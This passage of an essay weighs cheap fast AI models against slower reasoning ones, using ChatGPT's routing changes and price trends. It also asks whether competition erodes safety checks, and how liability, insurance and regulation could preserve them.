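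If the developer retrains the cheap model after every million answers, the reasoning model still produces one answer for every ten that customers receive. Someone who looked only at the customers' answers would conclude that heuristics had completely displaced deliberation, but deliberation has moved into training. It disappears only if the developer stops consulting the reasoning model. The cheap model then depends on old information, like the copiers in Rogers's model when nobody learns any more.

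The distilled model cannot work out a new answer when conditions change. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, an agent that had learned to choose actions without any reasoning earned an average reward 28% lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, while no reasoning agent's reward fell by more than 10%. This is indirect evidence about distillation, because the agent learned by trial and error. Learning from a reasoning model's answers might have prepared it for a wider range of situations.

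In Wen and colleagues' experiment, R1 wrote programs to play Freeway and Snake. Its programs scored 0.94 at the slowest pace in Freeway, where a standard search method finds a safe route, but never above 0.24 in Snake, where no simple method is enough. How much deliberation a developer can move into a fixed rule therefore depends on whether the task has a compact rule.

OpenAI has moved one kind of conversation from a slow model to a fast one. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had begun testing a system that could switch sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 3 October, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that the updated GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model. ChatGPT would now send these conversations to Instant, which responds sooner, when users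 had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. The notes give no figures for the comparison, and OpenAI does not say whether it used distillation.

### What prices favour

Price trends help both cheap models and expensive reasoning. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled the prices of running language models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. Better algorithms alone accounted for a factor of about 3. Meanwhile, the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because they were larger and did more reasoning.

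A result that needed expensive reasoning one year may therefore be cheap to produce the next. Agents may still deliberate as much or more, because lower prices make more reasoning worthwhile. If the check in the earlier example cost 0.012 instead of 0.06, a second check after a favourable prediction would become worthwhile, because it improves the decision by 0.032. However, a lower price per token does not help a user who dislikes waiting unless the answer also arrives sooner.

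Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running the tests, not what customers bought. Rising prices for the most advanced models show that developers are offering more reasoning, but they don't show what share of decisions are made with it.

### What developers and users choose

ChatGPT provides some evidence on users' choices. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that such routers were not new, although the launch drew a lot of attention to them. OpenAI then let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman expected most users to want Auto.

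In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic routing to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* credits *Wired* with noticing the change in an update dated 11 December.

The sources disagree about why OpenAI made its fastest models the default on ChatGPT's Free and Go tiers. OpenAI said the change would "maximise choice", according to the announcement quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. Gizmodo's headline attributes it to cost. The Decoder suggests that most users do not want to wait several minutes for an answer, and notes that OpenAI had already added a button to cut the model's thinking short.

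*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), an unsigned summary, reports that the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from less than 1% to 7% but reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. If these figures are right, few free users chose reasoning when they had to ask for it, and some disliked getting it automatically. But free users pay nothing for either kind of answer, so OpenAI had a financial reason to remove the router for them even if they had been happy to wait.

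Paying users also value speed. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at its Standard and Light settings because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses". After further testing, it made another small cut to Standard in February. It had also reduced thinking time at the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it for users who wanted more thorough answers.

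Other evidence shows continuing demand for deliberation. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. In June 2025 OpenAI had released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer, for difficult questions where waiting a few minutes was worthwhile. In OpenAI's own evaluation, reviewers preferred o3-pro's answers to o3's in every category, but this does not show how many customers were willing to wait.

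In some cases, a cheaper reasoning model also replaced a more expensive one. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that could still reason. Free and Go users could use the same model by selecting Thinking.

These choices favour fast models for casual questions and slow ones for difficult work, with routers or users deciding between them. Fast and slow models can both keep a share of use because they suit different tasks, whereas strategies in the population models coexist because each does better when it is rare. The provider's default settings also affect those shares, especially if users rarely change them.

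### Will competition remove safety checks?

Some deliberation protects people other than the agent's user. An agent might check whether a payment is fraudulent, whether a command would delete someone's data, or whether a human should approve its next action. If a check delays every action and prevents harm only occasionally, a competitor can save time and money by leaving it out.

Hendrycks gives a hypothetical example of how this could happen. People check AI systems' outputs carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency", and competitors that keep checking fall behind. He accepts that firms have some economic incentives to make models safer, but believes the desire for performance has outweighed them. His evidence is that developers moved from programs with explicit rules to neural networks that perform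 better but are harder to inspect. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that they removed checks they already had.

Speed can also make human checks ineffective even when they remain in place. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that competition requires automated traders to act much faster than their human overseers, who then have less chance to react when something goes wrong. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it.

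An operator may drop a worthwhile check if it doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose one action in 10,000 causes harm worth 2,000, an average of 0.20 per action. A check that costs 0.05 per action prevents 90% of this harm, saving 0.18. An operator that pays for all the harm should therefore keep the check. If it pays for only a quarter, the check saves it just 0.045, which is less than the check costs, so it does better without one.

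The check could disappear even if operators paid for all the harm they caused. Over 5,000 actions, an operator without the check saves 250 and has a 61% chance of causing no harm. Other operators comparing profits over this period would usually conclude that the check wasted money and copy the operator without it. Selection would then remove the check because failures are rare, even though keeping it would be more profitable in the long run.

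### How the market could reward checks

Liability addresses the first problem by making operators pay for more of the harm they cause. It does not automatically solve the second, because operators pay only after a failure, and one that goes bankrupt may never pay in full. Compulsory insurance could help with both. In the example, an insurer that charged the expected cost of the harm would ask for 0.20 per action from an operator without the check and 0.02 from one with it. The careful operator would then pay 0.07 per action, including the cost of the check, and its advantage would show up immediately. This works only if the insurer can verify that the check takes place.

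Buyers can also reward reliability if they measure it. OpenAI tested o3-pro by asking each question four times and counting the question as passed only if all four answers were correct. This magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time passes 92% of questions, while one that is right 90% of the time passes 66%. But buyers have less reason to pay for checks that protect other people, so their demand cannot fully replace liability.

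Developers sometimes respond to problems without waiting for a legal claim. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. But the monitoring caught the problem only after the model had answered users, which would be too late for an irreversible action.

A standard that requires everyone to perform a check can remove the advantage of skipping it. Hendrycks recommends regulating AI as governments regulate aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve new aircraft before they enter service, so a manufacturer cannot get ahead of its rivals by skipping approval. Hendrycks reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. Better technology may explain part of that fall, but a competitive industry still became much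 safer while keeping slow and expensive checks. He warns that aviation's rules often came after fatal accidents, and wants regulators to act earlier with AI.

Where agents act too fast for a person to approve each decision, regulators could require pauses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests stopping interactions between AI systems, or returning them to earlier strategies, when their behaviour crosses a set threshold. Exchanges paused trading during the 2010 crash. Like a batch auction, a pause that applies to everyone gives people time to deliberate without letting a faster rival exploit the delay.
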